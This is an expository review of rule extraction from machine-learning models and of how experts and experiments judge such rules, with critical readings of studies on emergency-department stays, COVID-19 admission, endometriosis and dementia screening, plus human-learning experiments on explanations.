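Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. A unit with two inputs, both with a weight of 1, computes exactly AND if the constant is −1 and exactly OR if it is 0. For example, if "hot" is 0.8 true and "shaking" is 0.7 true, "hot AND shaking" is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5 true. A weight of −1 applies NOT to that input. If every weight is −1, 0 or 1 and the constants match those of logical operations, a reader can copy the formula from the network unit by unit with 100% fidelity.

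Ordinary training produces fractional weights, so the paper compares three ways of pushing them to whole numbers. Two always reach whole numbers but can leave units that match no logical operation, and the formulas for those units are only approximate. The third gives exact formulas more readily but doesn't always reach whole numbers. It reached them in none of ten trials on breast cancer data and in nine of ten on heart disease data, where its average accuracy was 57%, slightly worse than predicting that every patient is healthy.

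The paper reports one fully exact formula across six small benchmarks. It comes from MONK-3, an artificial problem about classifying robots, and is "NOT (body shape OR jacket colour)", where each name stands for one particular shape or colour. The formula is 97.2% accurate, but accuracy averaged 71.4% over ten trials on the same problem, so a user would have to train several networks and hope that one turned out this well.

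The paper also highlights a formula for heart disease that uses 5 of 22 inputs, including blood pressure, maximum heart rate and the number of blocked vessels. Roughly, it classifies a patient as healthy if they have all the reassuring signs on either of two short lists. Any cardiologist would recognise these signs, and the stated accuracy is 85%. But in the paper's results table, the method behind this formula has an accuracy of 60.0% in all ten trials, because it gave every patient the same answer. The formula can't have come from those trials, and the paper doesn't explain its origin.

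### Images

Rules about single pixels mean nothing to a reader, and they also depend on exact positions: the same digit drawn slightly further to the left would light up other pixels. Burkhardt and colleagues tried to solve this with convolutional rules, which describe a small window that slides across the image. A literal then refers to a position within the window. For a window three pixels wide and three high, a rule could be:

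(middle right is white AND bottom centre is black) OR bottom right is white

The computer evaluates the rule at each position, as an image network applies its filters. Burkhardt and colleagues draw each alternative as a small picture, where white and black mark pixels that must be that colour and grey marks pixels that don't matter.

The method needs a network whose units can output only two values, so that a logical formula can replace each filter. The researchers replaced such networks with formulas, layer by layer, on three sets of images: handwritten digits, clothing and colour photographs. The formulas matched the network's output more often than rules obtained by simply querying it, especially on the photographs, but were less accurate than the network on all three sets.

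The pictures are of limited help. Formulas with few alternatives often highlighted a single pixel. Those with many alternatives, up to 300 in one test, produced too many pictures to look at, so the researchers added them together into one image that resembles a typical digit or ankle boot. The combined image no longer shows which pixels have to occur together, so it doesn't represent the rule. On the digits, the pictures made sense only when the window was as large as the whole image and therefore couldn't slide.

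Burkhardt and colleagues say that the formulas for real-world data are too large for people to inspect, and see more promise in verifying them by computer.

### Checking a rule on every input

The fidelity scores above come from samples of cases. To be certain that the network always predicts a fault when a machine is hot and shaking, the engineer would have to solve a problem that Wurm showed to be co-NP-complete. Part of the proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions. Wurm constructs a network whose output reaches 1 only when its input satisfies all the conditions, so the rule "the output is always below 1" holds exactly when no assignment satisfies them. A fast method for checking rules on every such network would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, which would prove that P = NP.

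A rule is much easier to disprove than to prove. One machine that breaks the rule is enough to disprove it, and anyone can check that the machine does so by running the network once. No equally short demonstration is known for a true rule.

Monotonicity is just as hard to check after training. This is a good reason to build it into the network from the start if an expert insists that more vibration must never lower the predicted risk.

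These results concern the worst case, and a particular small network may be quick to check. If it isn't, the engineer can test the rule on randomly chosen cases instead. If it holds in all of 1,000 cases, she can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of cases of the same kind. This bound doesn't apply to kinds of machine that the sample didn't include.

Wurm also studied whole sets of rules. It is at least as hard to determine whether a set contradicts itself, or whether it settles the output for every input. No finite list of ordinary if-then rules can fully determine a network's numerical output, such as a fault score, unless the score is the same for every input. The network can always be altered slightly without breaking any of the rules. Rules can still match every final yes-or-no answer, as in *NN2Rules*.

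### Whether the same rules come back

Suppose the engineer retrains the network next year, extracts the rules again and finds that they use different sensors. She needs to know whether the machines have changed or whether the method would have given different rules anyway.

Most of the available evidence is about the size of rule sets. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with different parts of the data and newly trained networks. On the artificial problem, ECLAIRE produced an average of 87 rules with a standard deviation of 16, while REM-D produced an average of 3,337 with a standard deviation of 6,281. One REM-D run could therefore give a few hundred rules and another well over ten thousand. The researchers attribute this variation to decision trees, which can change a lot when the data change a little. REM-D multiplies these changes each time it replaces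 a condition.

ECLAIRE was less consistent when Trieu and Son ran it on the same problem with a different network design. Its accuracy was 99.5% on one part of the data and about 65% on another.

Two rule sets can also perform equally well but contain different rules. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that discarding half of the training data during extraction reduced the number of rules by about half and lowered fidelity by no more than half a percentage point. An expert who read the longer set would study many rules that made almost no difference to the predictions.

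The extracted rules also depend on the method. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) compares three methods on the same data. RuleFit tended to give short rules with slightly different thresholds, SIRUS gave more rules with a single condition, and the paper's own method gave a complete decision tree. An engineer could reasonably understand the problem differently depending on which method was used.

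She would most like to know whether the same literals and thresholds recur from run to run, but none of these papers measures that directly. Trieu and Son come closest. They found that the same two inputs dominated their programs on all five parts of the data, but only two inputs mattered in that problem. In the factory, a rule could use temperature after one run and bearing age after the next, with little effect on fidelity.

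### Thirteen rules for an emergency department

Many models for hospital records are tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many small decision trees. According to *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (2014), a rule from a single tree may be unreliable because its prediction often rests on only part of the data. There are also far too many rules to read. *RuleExplorer* (2024) deals with ensembles of tens of thousands of rules, and notes that shortened lists lose fidelity and drop rare rules that can be important in practice.

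TE2Rules is a method for producing such a shortened list. It explains one outcome at a time, for example "long stay":

1. Turn the path from the top of a tree to each of its nodes into a candidate rule.
2. Keep the candidates that cover some of the ensemble's "long stay" predictions and are precise enough.
3. Join pairs of candidates with AND to make stricter rules, and test those as well.
4. Choose the smallest group of rules that together cover all the "long stay" predictions.

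Sulaiman, Stylianides and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging machine learning and rule extraction for enhanced transparency*, applied TE2Rules to 410,927 visits to the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Their ensemble of 100 trees used ten inputs to predict whether a patient would stay longer than four and a half hours. It was right on 69.9% of test visits, compared with about 61% for predicting a long stay for every visit. TE2Rules reduced the ensemble to seven rules for short stays and six for long ones. According to the abstract, the research "provides actionable insights for optimizing patient flow and resource allocation".

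The rules for short stays match 96.9% of the ensemble's predictions, and those for long stays match 88.2%. The literals are things that emergency staff know, such as age, arrival by ambulance and triage level. Six of the 13 rules give a fair impression:

| Rule | Share of visits covered | Correct when it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Long: aged 30 or over, known means of arrival, triage level "urgent" or higher | 74.8% | 68.6% |
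| Long: main complaint is abdominal pain | 11.5% | 78.4% |
| Long: aged 70 or under, triage level "emergent" or higher | 7.5% | 62.8% |
| Short: triage level "less urgent" or "non-urgent" | 7.1% | 81.3% |
| Short: aged 39 to 45, "urgent", not admitted, and four other conditions | 1.8% | 55.3% |
| Short: left without being seen | 1.3% | 92.3% |

The researchers required a precision of 90%, measured as agreement with the ensemble. The last column shows how often each rule matches how long patients really stayed, and for most rules this is far below 90%. The rule for emergent patients aged 70 or under is right 62.8% of the time, barely more than the 61.3% of all visits that were long.

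The rules also contradict each other. In 49,364 visits (12% of the total), at least one rule predicts a short stay and another predicts a long one. This happens in half of the visits in which a short-stay rule fires. Sulaiman and colleagues leave how to choose between conflicting rules to future work, so a nurse with the printed list would have no prediction for these patients.

Three of the 13 rules depend on how the visit ended (whether the patient was admitted, was sent home, or left before being seen). Nobody knows this at triage, when a prediction would be most useful. The ensemble has the same flaw, because admission was its second most important input.

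Sulaiman and colleagues propose that staff allocate more resources in advance to patients who fit the first rule in the table. But that rule covers three quarters of all visits, so it gives staff little help in setting priorities. They also suggest that the rule about patients who leave unseen could reveal gaps in care, such as excessive waits. It may, but the department already records who left. And a manager whose only target was shorter stays could meet it by letting more patients leave unseen.

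The claim of actionable insights therefore rests on the rules being short, using familiar terms and imitating a moderately accurate model. The paper reports no ratings from clinicians and no use of the rules in any department. On Orgad and colleagues' scales, some of the suggestions are fairly concrete, but none has been validated. Simple arithmetic and checking when each input becomes known are enough to find the faults in these 13 rules. These checks cannot show whether better rules would change what a triage nurse does, or whether patients would then wait less.

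## Expert judgements of learned rules

The easiest way to find out whether doctors would follow a rule is to show it to them and ask. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001) did this in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* for two medical problems, screening for dementia and assessing the risk of intellectual disability. They ran a rule learner on each dataset with and without monotonicity constraints, which require every condition in a rule to affect the prediction in the direction doctors expect. They then asked experts how willing they would be to use each rule in practice. On average, the experts were more willing to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate as the unconstrained ones.

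### Mistakes that count as signs of health

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, had already tried this on the dementia problem. Their data came from people who were either healthy or mildly impaired, and included their answers to two short tests of memory and orientation. One rule list, learned from 300 of these records, begins:

IF the patient has more than 5 years of education AND does not know the date AND does not know the name of a nearby street THEN normal

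Here, not knowing the date counts as evidence that the patient is healthy. A learner can produce such a rule because it adds conditions one at a time. By the time it adds the last ones, few patients remain, and a chance pattern can look informative. Several conditions are also often about equally informative, and the learner picks one without checking it against medical knowledge. In an earlier exhaustive search, two researchers had found over 25,000 decision trees that fitted the same 20 training cases, and about 20 of those trees had five or fewer tests. With so many models that fit the data, a learner can often pick one that a doctor would accept.

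To set a constraint, the user declares, for example, that more mistakes in recalling an address can only make impairment more likely, and the learner discards any condition that contradicts this. Without constraints, the average rule list had 4.65 conditions, 2.13 of which violated the constraints. With them, it had 4.30 conditions and no violations. Accuracy was 90.6% without constraints and 90.7% with them.

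Pazzani and colleagues also reversed every constraint, so the learner could use only conditions that pointed the wrong way. Accuracy fell only to 88.1%. Accuracy hardly distinguishes sensible rules from perverse ones on this problem, so a doctor's opinion gives information that the computational tests do not provide.

Two neurologists then rated 32 rule lists, 16 of each kind. Each list was on its own sheet of paper, in random order, and the neurologists gave a score from 0 to 10 for how willing they would be to follow it when screening patients:

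| Average willingness, 0–10 | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist who had worked on the project for a year | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Neurologist with no connection to the project | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The neurologist on the project knew the aim was to create comprehensible rules, but the independent neurologist preferred the constrained lists by almost the same margin. Willingness also correlated more strongly with the number of violations (0.43 and 0.62 for the two neurologists) than with the number of conditions (0.21 and 0.02). Though it comes from only two people, this is some of the best evidence that experts care about monotonicity, which Barbiero and colleagues assume in their structural invariance.

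The independent neurologist still gave the constrained lists only 2.38 out of 10, perhaps because of rules like those in one constrained list printed in the paper. That list classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, however badly they do on the tests, and anyone with five years or less as impaired, however well they do. Every condition counts in the right direction, but no neurologist would want to screen patients this way. A rule can satisfy the monotonicity constraint and still have other faults that give experts reason to reject it.

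### Interest and the expert's own rules

In *Evaluation of Rule Interestingness Measures with a Clinical Dataset on Hepatitis*, Ohsaki and colleagues (2004) asked a medical expert to judge how interesting some learned rules about hepatitis were, and compared the judgements with statistical measures of interest. Some measures predicted the expert's interest fairly well. The best included recall, the share of all cases with the outcome that the rule covers, and the Jaccard index, which also penalises a rule for covering cases without the outcome. Different measures tended to pick out different rules, so the researchers suggested combining them. This could help to sort a long list of rules before a doctor reads it, but the judgements came from one doctor and concerned how interesting the rules were, not whether they were true or whether the doctor would use them.

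Researchers can also write down the expert's own rules before showing her any learned ones. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (Kovalerchuk and Fegley, 2025) describes a method that uses monotonicity to shorten the interview. Suppose an interviewer asks the factory engineer about the eight possible combinations of three warning signs: strong vibration, heat and old bearings. If she would stop a machine for heat alone, she would also stop it for heat plus either or both of the other signs, so the interviewer can skip three questions. Many signs would still require too many questions, so the method also groups detailed questions under broader ones.

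If the engineer's rules differ from the learned ones, comparing them shows which kinds of machine they disagree on, which a low rating doesn't. It doesn't show which rules are right, because the engineer may be mistaken or the data may contain too few machines of that kind. The interview also can't uncover exceptions to monotonicity, because it assumes there are none.

### Eighty rules for COVID-19

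Abkar, Mehrabi and colleagues (2026) used a much larger panel in *Designing an explainable algorithm based on XGBoost and genetic algorithm*. They wanted to predict which COVID-19 patients needed hospital admission and to explain each prediction with a rule. Their data covered 1,278 patients from one hospital in Iran, of whom 204 needed admission.

The main model, an ensemble of decision trees, makes the predictions, but the rules come from a second ensemble of small trees. The researchers trained this second ensemble on the patient records, extracted rules from it, and used a genetic algorithm to recombine and alter them. When the main model predicts that a patient needs hospital care, the system looks for an approved rule with the same conclusion and shows it as the explanation. The rule may therefore be unrelated to why the main model made its prediction.

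Ten health professionals from internal medicine, emergency medicine and infectious diseases judged 80 rules. For each rule, the researchers calculated a content validity index, a measure used in developing clinical questionnaires:

index = experts who call the rule "essential" or "desirable" / all experts

The researchers give the cut-off as 0.79 in their methods and 0.85 in their results. With a panel of ten, a rule needs eight approvals to meet the first cut-off and nine to meet the second. They kept 40 rules and report that the experts removed clinically implausible ones, including some with thresholds in the wrong direction. The 40 include exactly ten rules from each of four groups, which was the researchers' target, so it is unclear how many of the other 40 the experts rejected and how many were surplus.

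Many of the surviving rules look wrong. D-dimer is a marker of blood clotting, and ferritin and C-reactive protein are markers of inflammation. High values of all three are associated with severe COVID-19, as are low lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell):

| Approved rule | Index | Comparison with the patient data |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 70 or over, oxygen saturation 92% or less, C-reactive protein 50 or more ⇒ hospital | 0.89 | Every condition points the expected way |
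| No shortness of breath, ferritin 755.6 or less ⇒ hospital | 0.91 | Both conditions suggest milder illness |
| D-dimer 4.2 or more, lymphocytes 29.7% or more ⇒ hospital | 0.94 | No patient had a D-dimer above 3.9 |
| D-dimer 4.0 or more, lymphocytes 14.4% or less ⇒ no hospital | 0.89 | No patient matches, and both conditions suggest severe illness |
| Aged 65.5 or over, fever ⇒ no hospital | 0.94 | Older age is a known risk factor |
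| Aged 62.3 or over, fever, D-dimer 1.7 or less ⇒ hospital | 0.89 | Contradicts the rule above for a feverish 70-year-old with a D-dimer of 1 |

The reported statistics also don't fit the dataset. The paper gives the rule about patients without shortness of breath an accuracy of 77.9%. But 706 patients had no shortness of breath, and ferritin averaged 402 with a standard deviation of 180, so the rule must match hundreds of people. Only 204 patients in the dataset needed admission, so the rule must be wrong more often than it is right. The two rules that require a D-dimer of at least 4 supposedly apply to about a quarter of patients, but nobody in the data had a value that high.

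With ten raters, the index can only be a multiple of 0.1, but 35 of the 40 published values are not. Either the published table doesn't match what the panel saw, or a large majority of the ten doctors approved a rule that sends patients to hospital for having no shortness of breath. In either case, the index is not good evidence for these rules.

Researchers could guard against this by mixing in some rules with deliberately reversed conclusions. If the panel approved those too, its approval of the other rules would be weak evidence for them. Abkar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure agreement between the raters and haven't tried the system in a clinic.

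### One expert on endometriosis

In endometriosis, tissue similar to the lining of the uterus grows outside it, and diagnosis often takes years. Anbari Moghadam, Akhondzadeh Noughabi and Jahanian Sadatmahalleh (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning for endometriosis classification*, learned rules directly from the records of 1,489 women, 789 of whom had the disease. They showed the rules to an expert in gynaecology and endometriosis. After the review, they had 29 rules for telling patients from controls and 25 for assigning a stage of the disease. They don't report what they asked the expert or how many rules the expert changed or rejected, so readers can't use the review to judge how good the rules were.

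The top rule on their list is that a positive tumour marker means endometriosis. It matches 254 women, all of whom had the disease. This makes medical sense, since other studies have also linked the marker to endometriosis. However, the 254 positive results are 38.7% of those recorded, which implies that only about 656 women had a result. If doctors mostly ordered the test for women they already suspected of having the disease, the rule partly reflects their suspicion and would do worse as a screening test, which an expert could not tell from reading the rule.

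Other rules are harder to justify. One classifies a woman as a patient if she does sport, has no pain during intercourse and is at least 159 cm tall. Another includes not being a housewife as a condition. These rules belong to an ordered list, so they apply only to women whom no earlier rule matched, and their conditions may describe the remaining women more than the disease. Yet Anbari Moghadam and colleagues recommend the rules as quick screens that clinicians could apply directly.

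Even people who know the data well can misread a rule. One rule combines severe menstrual bleeding with a first period at 13 or later. In their summary, the researchers describe it as severe bleeding that began at 13 or later, which means something different.

The most intriguing rule assigns women to stage 4, the most severe stage, if they have a positive tumour marker, do sport and have no pelvic or lower back pain. It was right for 32 of 39 women, though most people would expect more severe disease to cause more pain. The rule could simply reflect which patients came to this institute, or it could be a clue that doctors should not be reassured by the absence of pain. The expert accepted the rule, but the paper doesn't discuss which explanation is more likely.

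### Scoring explanations against experts' criteria

Expert panels take time, and each new set of rules needs another review. Some researchers have therefore tried to record experts' criteria once and have a computer apply them to each new set. In some fields the criteria already exist. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues, 2024) proposes metrics for how well a model agrees with an established clinical protocol written as rules.

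Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, worked with experts in cosmology, psychology and medicine. They score groups of input features, such as a patch of pixels or a set of words. A surgeon thinks in terms of the liver and the gallbladder, so a useful group of pixels should coincide with an organ. Where experts have marked the organs, the alignment of a group g with the best-matching expert group g* is:

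A(g) = pixels in both g and g* / pixels in either g or g*

Each pixel's score is the average alignment of all the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does. The FIX score is the average of these scores over all pixels. For some datasets, the experts supplied a formula instead of markings. On maps of matter in the universe, for example, a group scores well if it contains only dense clusters or only empty regions.

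Take an invented picture with ten pixels in a row, where the gallbladder covers pixels 1–4 and the liver covers 5–10. A method proposes two groups:

- Pixels 1–5 share four pixels with the gallbladder and cover five between them, so A = 4/5 = 0.8.
- Pixels 5–8 share four pixels with the liver and cover six between them, so A = 4/6 ≈ 0.67.

Pixels 1–4 score 0.8 each, pixel 5 scores the average of 0.8 and 0.67, pixels 6–8 score 0.67 each, and pixels 9 and 10 score 0. The FIX score is 0.59. A method that put the whole picture into one group would score higher, although a surgeon would learn nothing from it, because the group would share six of its ten pixels with the liver and every pixel would score 0.6.

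In the benchmark, too, treating the whole image as one group scored 0.46 on images of gallbladder surgery, while the best real method scored 0.36. On the maps of matter, random groups scored 0.551 and the best method 0.559. Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods align poorly with expert knowledge, which seems right. But a high score on the benchmark would not necessarily mean that experts found the groups useful.

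The same research group went on to score written explanations by language models. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), in *T-FIX*, assembled criteria for seven tasks with ten experts. One criterion for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that being over 65 increases the risk of rapid progression. A language model applies the criteria in four steps:

1. Break the explanation into separate claims and merge repetitions.
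2. Discard claims that have no basis in the patient's data or don't explain the prediction. On average, 77% pass.
3. For each criterion, collect the related claims and label their match as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).
4. Give each claim its best score on any criterion, and average over all the claims, counting discarded ones as 0.

Suppose an explanation of a high sepsis risk has five claims. Two, a high temperature and a fast heart rate, each match a criterion completely. A vague remark about blood pressure matches partially. The patient's age of 37 matches no criterion, and the fifth claim, "visible distress", has no basis in the record. The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.5.

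A language model drafted the criteria from the scientific literature, and the experts left about 90% of the draft unchanged. The draft may have been very good, but the experts may also have missed omissions, because it is easier to approve a list than to notice what is missing from it.

Havaldar and colleagues tested six language models available in January 2026. Scores were mostly between 0.63 and 0.91 in cosmology and psychology, and lower in medicine, where the best sepsis score was 0.56. Elaborate prompts, such as telling the model to question itself, did not reliably help. Models that answered more accurately did not consistently give explanations closer to the experts' criteria, so a doctor can't reliably judge an answer's accuracy by how expert its explanation sounds.

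The evidence that the automatic scores match experts' judgement is encouraging but limited. Six doctoral students in machine learning, trained by the experts, checked 35 explanations, with two students for each, and agreement was moderate to substantial. The experts themselves examined 10 to 20 examples per task and largely agreed with the labels, especially in physics and psychology. In medicine, agreement was high only after the researchers revised the prompts in response to the experts' feedback. Revising prompts this way is sensible when building a tool, but agreement afterwards is weaker evidence than agreement on fresh cases with new experts.

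The score also doesn't penalize omissions. An explanation with one well-chosen claim scores 1, even if it leaves out the most alarming fact about the patient. A claim that matches no criterion scores 0, even if it is true and important. If the factory's network had found a rhythm in the vibration that predicts faults, an explanation that included it would score lower than one that mentioned only heat and shaking.

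### Plausible rules and new ones

Experts who read a rule can mostly judge whether it fits what they already know. An unfamiliar rule may be an artefact of the data or a discovery, and experts may not be able to tell which from reading it.

Suppose the engineer reads 80 rules. Fifty are true and familiar, 20 are artefacts, and 10 are true and new to her. She keeps all the familiar ones. She can't tell the others apart, so she keeps a fifth of each:

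| Invented example | Before her review | After her review |
|---|---|---|
| True and familiar | 50 | 50 |
| Artefacts | 20 | 4 |
| True and new | 10 | 2 |
| Share of rules that are true | 75% | 93% |

The review raises the share of true rules from 75% to 93%, but it removes eight of the ten discoveries, and 50 of the 56 remaining rules repeat what she already knew. She would also accept artefacts that look sensible, which might include the tumour marker rule if it reflects who had the test.

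How much this matters depends on what the rules are for. If the factory wants a checklist for new staff, losing the discoveries matters little, and the artefacts could do harm. Pazzani and colleagues similarly wanted a screening rule that doctors would follow, and their constraints did not reduce accuracy. A research team looking for new causes of bearing failure has more reason to keep the odd rules. Ranking rules by unexpectedness, in Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin's sense, would put many of the rules that a plausibility filter deletes at the top of the list.

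Pazzani and colleagues saw this difficulty and noted that trying to explain violations of medical expectations might lead to new insights. They planned a softer constraint that would allow a violation when no acceptable condition was informative enough. This seems better than a ban because it would still allow surprising rules but require stronger evidence for them.

Reviewers could also say separately whether a rule is familiar, whether they can think of a mechanism for it, and whether they would act on it. Researchers could then test the unfamiliar rules on new data before discarding them. None of the studies here reports testing rejected rules this way, so nobody knows how many discoveries, if any, their filters removed.

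### From approval to use

A low rating can save the cost of a trial. When an independent neurologist gives a set of rule lists an average of 0.25 out of 10, there is little point in testing them in a clinic. A high rating is harder to interpret, because the neurologists had no patient in front of them and risked nothing by saying they would follow a rule. They might act differently in a busy clinic, or forget the rule.

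An expert may also rate a rule highly because she already follows it. The engineer would probably give the machine-fault rule full marks, since she has been stopping hot, shaking machines for years. But reading it would not change her decisions, so for her it would not be an actionable explanation. She might give a strange rule about bearing age 4 out of 10 and still check the bearings after reading it.

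## Experiments on learning from machine-made rules

A high rating shows that an expert likes a rule, but not that the rule makes anyone better at the task. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning, the last of which requires people to improve. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, summarise them:

- A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data.
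- It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules or a program.
- It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches people what it has learned, and they then perform better than people who studied the training data alone.

The factory's network meets the weak criterion, and the network together with the machine-fault rule extracted from it arguably meets the strong one. Finding out whether they also meet the ultra-strong criterion requires an experiment with people.

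### Measuring the effect of an explanation

The experiment needs two groups of similar people. One group briefly studies a set of examples. The other studies an explanation that the machine produced from those examples. Both groups then put the material away and answer new questions. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the explanatory effect as:

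effect = mean score with the explanation − mean score after studying only the examples

The explanation is beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative. Suppose ten trainees join the factory. Five study the records of 20 machines, and the other five study the machine-fault rule. Each trainee then predicts whether ten other machines will fail:

| Invented example | Correct predictions out of 10 | Mean |
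|---|---|---|
| Studied the records only | 5, 7, 6, 4, 8 | 6.0 |
| Studied the rule | 8, 9, 7, 8, 8 | 8.0 |

The effect is 8.0 − 6.0 = +2.0. Groups this small can differ by chance, so the factory would need a statistical test before concluding that the rule helped.

This test compares rules only with studying examples, so a rule could pass and still be less useful than an hour with an experienced colleague. Even a clear rule could have no effect if trainees can easily spot the same pattern in the records.

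### Learning a program from examples

All four experiments below use inductive logic programming, which learns a program from examples and background facts. The facts might include "John is the father of Mary" and "Mary is the mother of Harry". The learner also receives pairs of people for whom some unnamed relation holds, such as John and Harry, and pairs for whom it doesn't. It searches for a program that, combined with the facts, implies all of the positive examples and none of the negative ones. With enough examples, it might find:

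- x is a grandparent of y IF x is a parent of z AND z is a parent of y.
- x is a parent of y IF x is the father of y.
- x is a parent of y IF x is the mother of y.

The facts include only fathers and mothers, so the learner has invented "parent" as a helper concept. It would give this concept a name like "p1", and a person would have to recognise that it means "parent". With the helper, the program needs only three rules to define either grandparents or great-grandparents, compared with four and eight without it.

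The machine-fault rule describes one machine at a time, whereas these rules describe how several things are related. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, gives the example of relations among genes, proteins and compounds, which are hard to express as a fixed list of features for each case. But the learner has far more possible programs to search. Some systems narrow the search with templates, such as "P(x, y) IF Q(x, z) AND R(z, y)", and look only for ways to fill in P, Q and R.

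### A rule that people could use but not find

Muggleton and colleagues first tested what makes such programs easy to read. They showed programs for four family relations to 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, the language of the rules, and asked seven questions about each program. Students who correctly named the "grandparent" relation answered 6.56 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.04 for those who gave a wrong name. For "ancestor", whose definition refers to itself, the averages were 5.75 and 3.08. Recognising a concept may help people apply it, but the researchers note that working through the questions may also help people recognise the concept.

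Adding a helper concept did not generally make the programs easier to use. The only sign of a benefit, which could be due to chance, was for the great-grandparent relation, where the helper shortened the program most. It appeared only among students who saw meaningless labels in place of "father" and "mother" and had not yet tried to name the relation.

The test of Michie's ultra-strong criterion used 43 other students who also knew Prolog. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in fictitious chemistry, so that nobody could rely on what they knew about families. They assigned the students at random to two conditions:

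- 22 students studied examples, tried to write down the rule and answered seven questions. They then saw the machine's rules and answered seven similar questions.
- 21 students did an unrelated task first, then saw the machine's rules and answered the questions.

Only one of the 22 students found the correct rule from the examples, and the researchers left this student out of the analysis. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers before seeing the machine's rules and 5.24 afterwards. Students who received the rules without first studying the examples averaged 4.33.

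Part of the rise from 1.76 to 5.24 could come from practice, since those students had already taken a similar test. The students in the other condition had not, so a fairer estimate of the effect is 4.33 − 1.76 = 2.57 questions out of seven. Leaving out the successful student makes little difference, since including that perfect score would only raise the unaided average to 2.00.

Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The effect is large, and the design rules out the most obvious alternative explanations. But the researchers chose a relation that is hard to discover and easy to apply, and they chose readers who already knew the language of the rules, so the result shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

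### Explanations that lowered performance

Ai and colleagues then looked for harmful explanations as well as helpful ones. They began with noughts and crosses but found no consistent effect among British undergraduates, German schoolchildren or online workers. They suspected that the adults already played too well to improve and that the explanations overwhelmed the children.

They therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which two players take turns claiming territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning combinations match the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

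A program learned winning strategies in terms of "pairs". A player has a pair when they hold two territories of a winning combination and the third is free. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, had a short training session, and then chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the same positions. During training, everyone saw the correct moves, and half also saw explanations of the learned strategy in words and pictures, including why the wrong moves were wrong.

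The main analysis covers 58 online workers whose scores before training were near the average, 29 in each group. The p-values in the table give the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had made no difference:

| Position | Learned strategy | Result with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Can win in one move | Complete a winning combination | No clear difference |
| Can win in two moves | Get two pairs and leave the opponent with none | Better than without explanations (p = 0.028) |
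| Can win in three moves | Get one pair, let the opponent block it, then get two pairs and leave the opponent with none | Scores fell after training (p = 0.005) |

The advice for a win in two is useful because the opponent can block only one pair. The advice for a win in three is also correct, but people did worse after reading it. Some participants described their strategy for these positions, and none of their 86 answers counted as high quality. A player who remembers only "get one pair" may do worse than one who just looks at the board.

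University students also took part, but the performance analysis included only nine of them, two of whom had no explanations. These numbers are too small to confirm or contradict the main result.

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a conjecture they call the cognitive window, under which a rule helps only if it is small enough for people to take in and takes less work to apply than solving the problem without it. This resembles Michie's earlier idea of a "human window", a class of programs that require neither too much memory nor too much calculation. A table listing the best move for every position requires no calculation but is far too long to memorise, while the instruction "consider every possible continuation" is easy to remember but takes too much calculation.

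To measure size, the researchers treat a learner as someone searching through possible programs. If each rule follows one of m templates, uses p basic concepts and has at most j conditions, the number of possible programs with n rules is:

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

The Island Game strategy uses four templates, two basic concepts and up to two conditions per rule. That gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possibilities for each rule, and 32ⁿ for a program of n rules. Ai and colleagues used the participants' written descriptions to judge how many rules each group could handle:

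| Size of program | Possible programs |
|---|---|
| Two rules, the limit for online workers | 32² = 1,024 |
| Four rules, the limit for students | 32⁴ = 1,048,576 |
| Seven rules, the full strategy for a win in three | 32⁷ ≈ 34 billion |

The conjecture predicts harm when a program exceeds the limit, as the strategy for a win in three does.

The effort of using a rule is measured by the number of symbols a person has to keep track of while applying it. A board of nine squares counts as ten symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself. The rule for winning in one move is just to look for a winning move, which players would do anyway, so it saves no effort. Counting pairs saves effort in positions that take two moves to win, because players don't have to imagine every reply.

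The conjecture fits the results, but this experiment is not a strong test of it. The researchers derived the limits from the same participants whose scores the limits are supposed to explain. It is also odd to model the reader of an explanation as searching through a million programs, since an explanation is meant to make that search unnecessary. The experiment used only one strategy of each size, so something other than length may have made the longest one confusing.

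Even so, the cognitive window addresses how long a rule can be, which the Standard Interpretable Model leaves to the designer. It also implies that a short rule can be useless if it doesn't save the reader any work.

### Teaching merging before sorting

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested whether a long procedure is easier to learn in parts. Participants put pictures of fruit in order of weight. The weights were hidden, and participants could compare only two fruits at a time on a virtual balance. They had lessons on merging two rows that were already in order and on sorting a jumbled row of six to ten fruits.

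The researchers recruited 124 online workers and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were near the average. Half learned merging first and half learned sorting first. About half of each group also received explanations of merging, based on a program the machine had learned. Nobody received explanations of sorting. Everyone took a sorting test at the end, scored by how closely their order matched the correct one.

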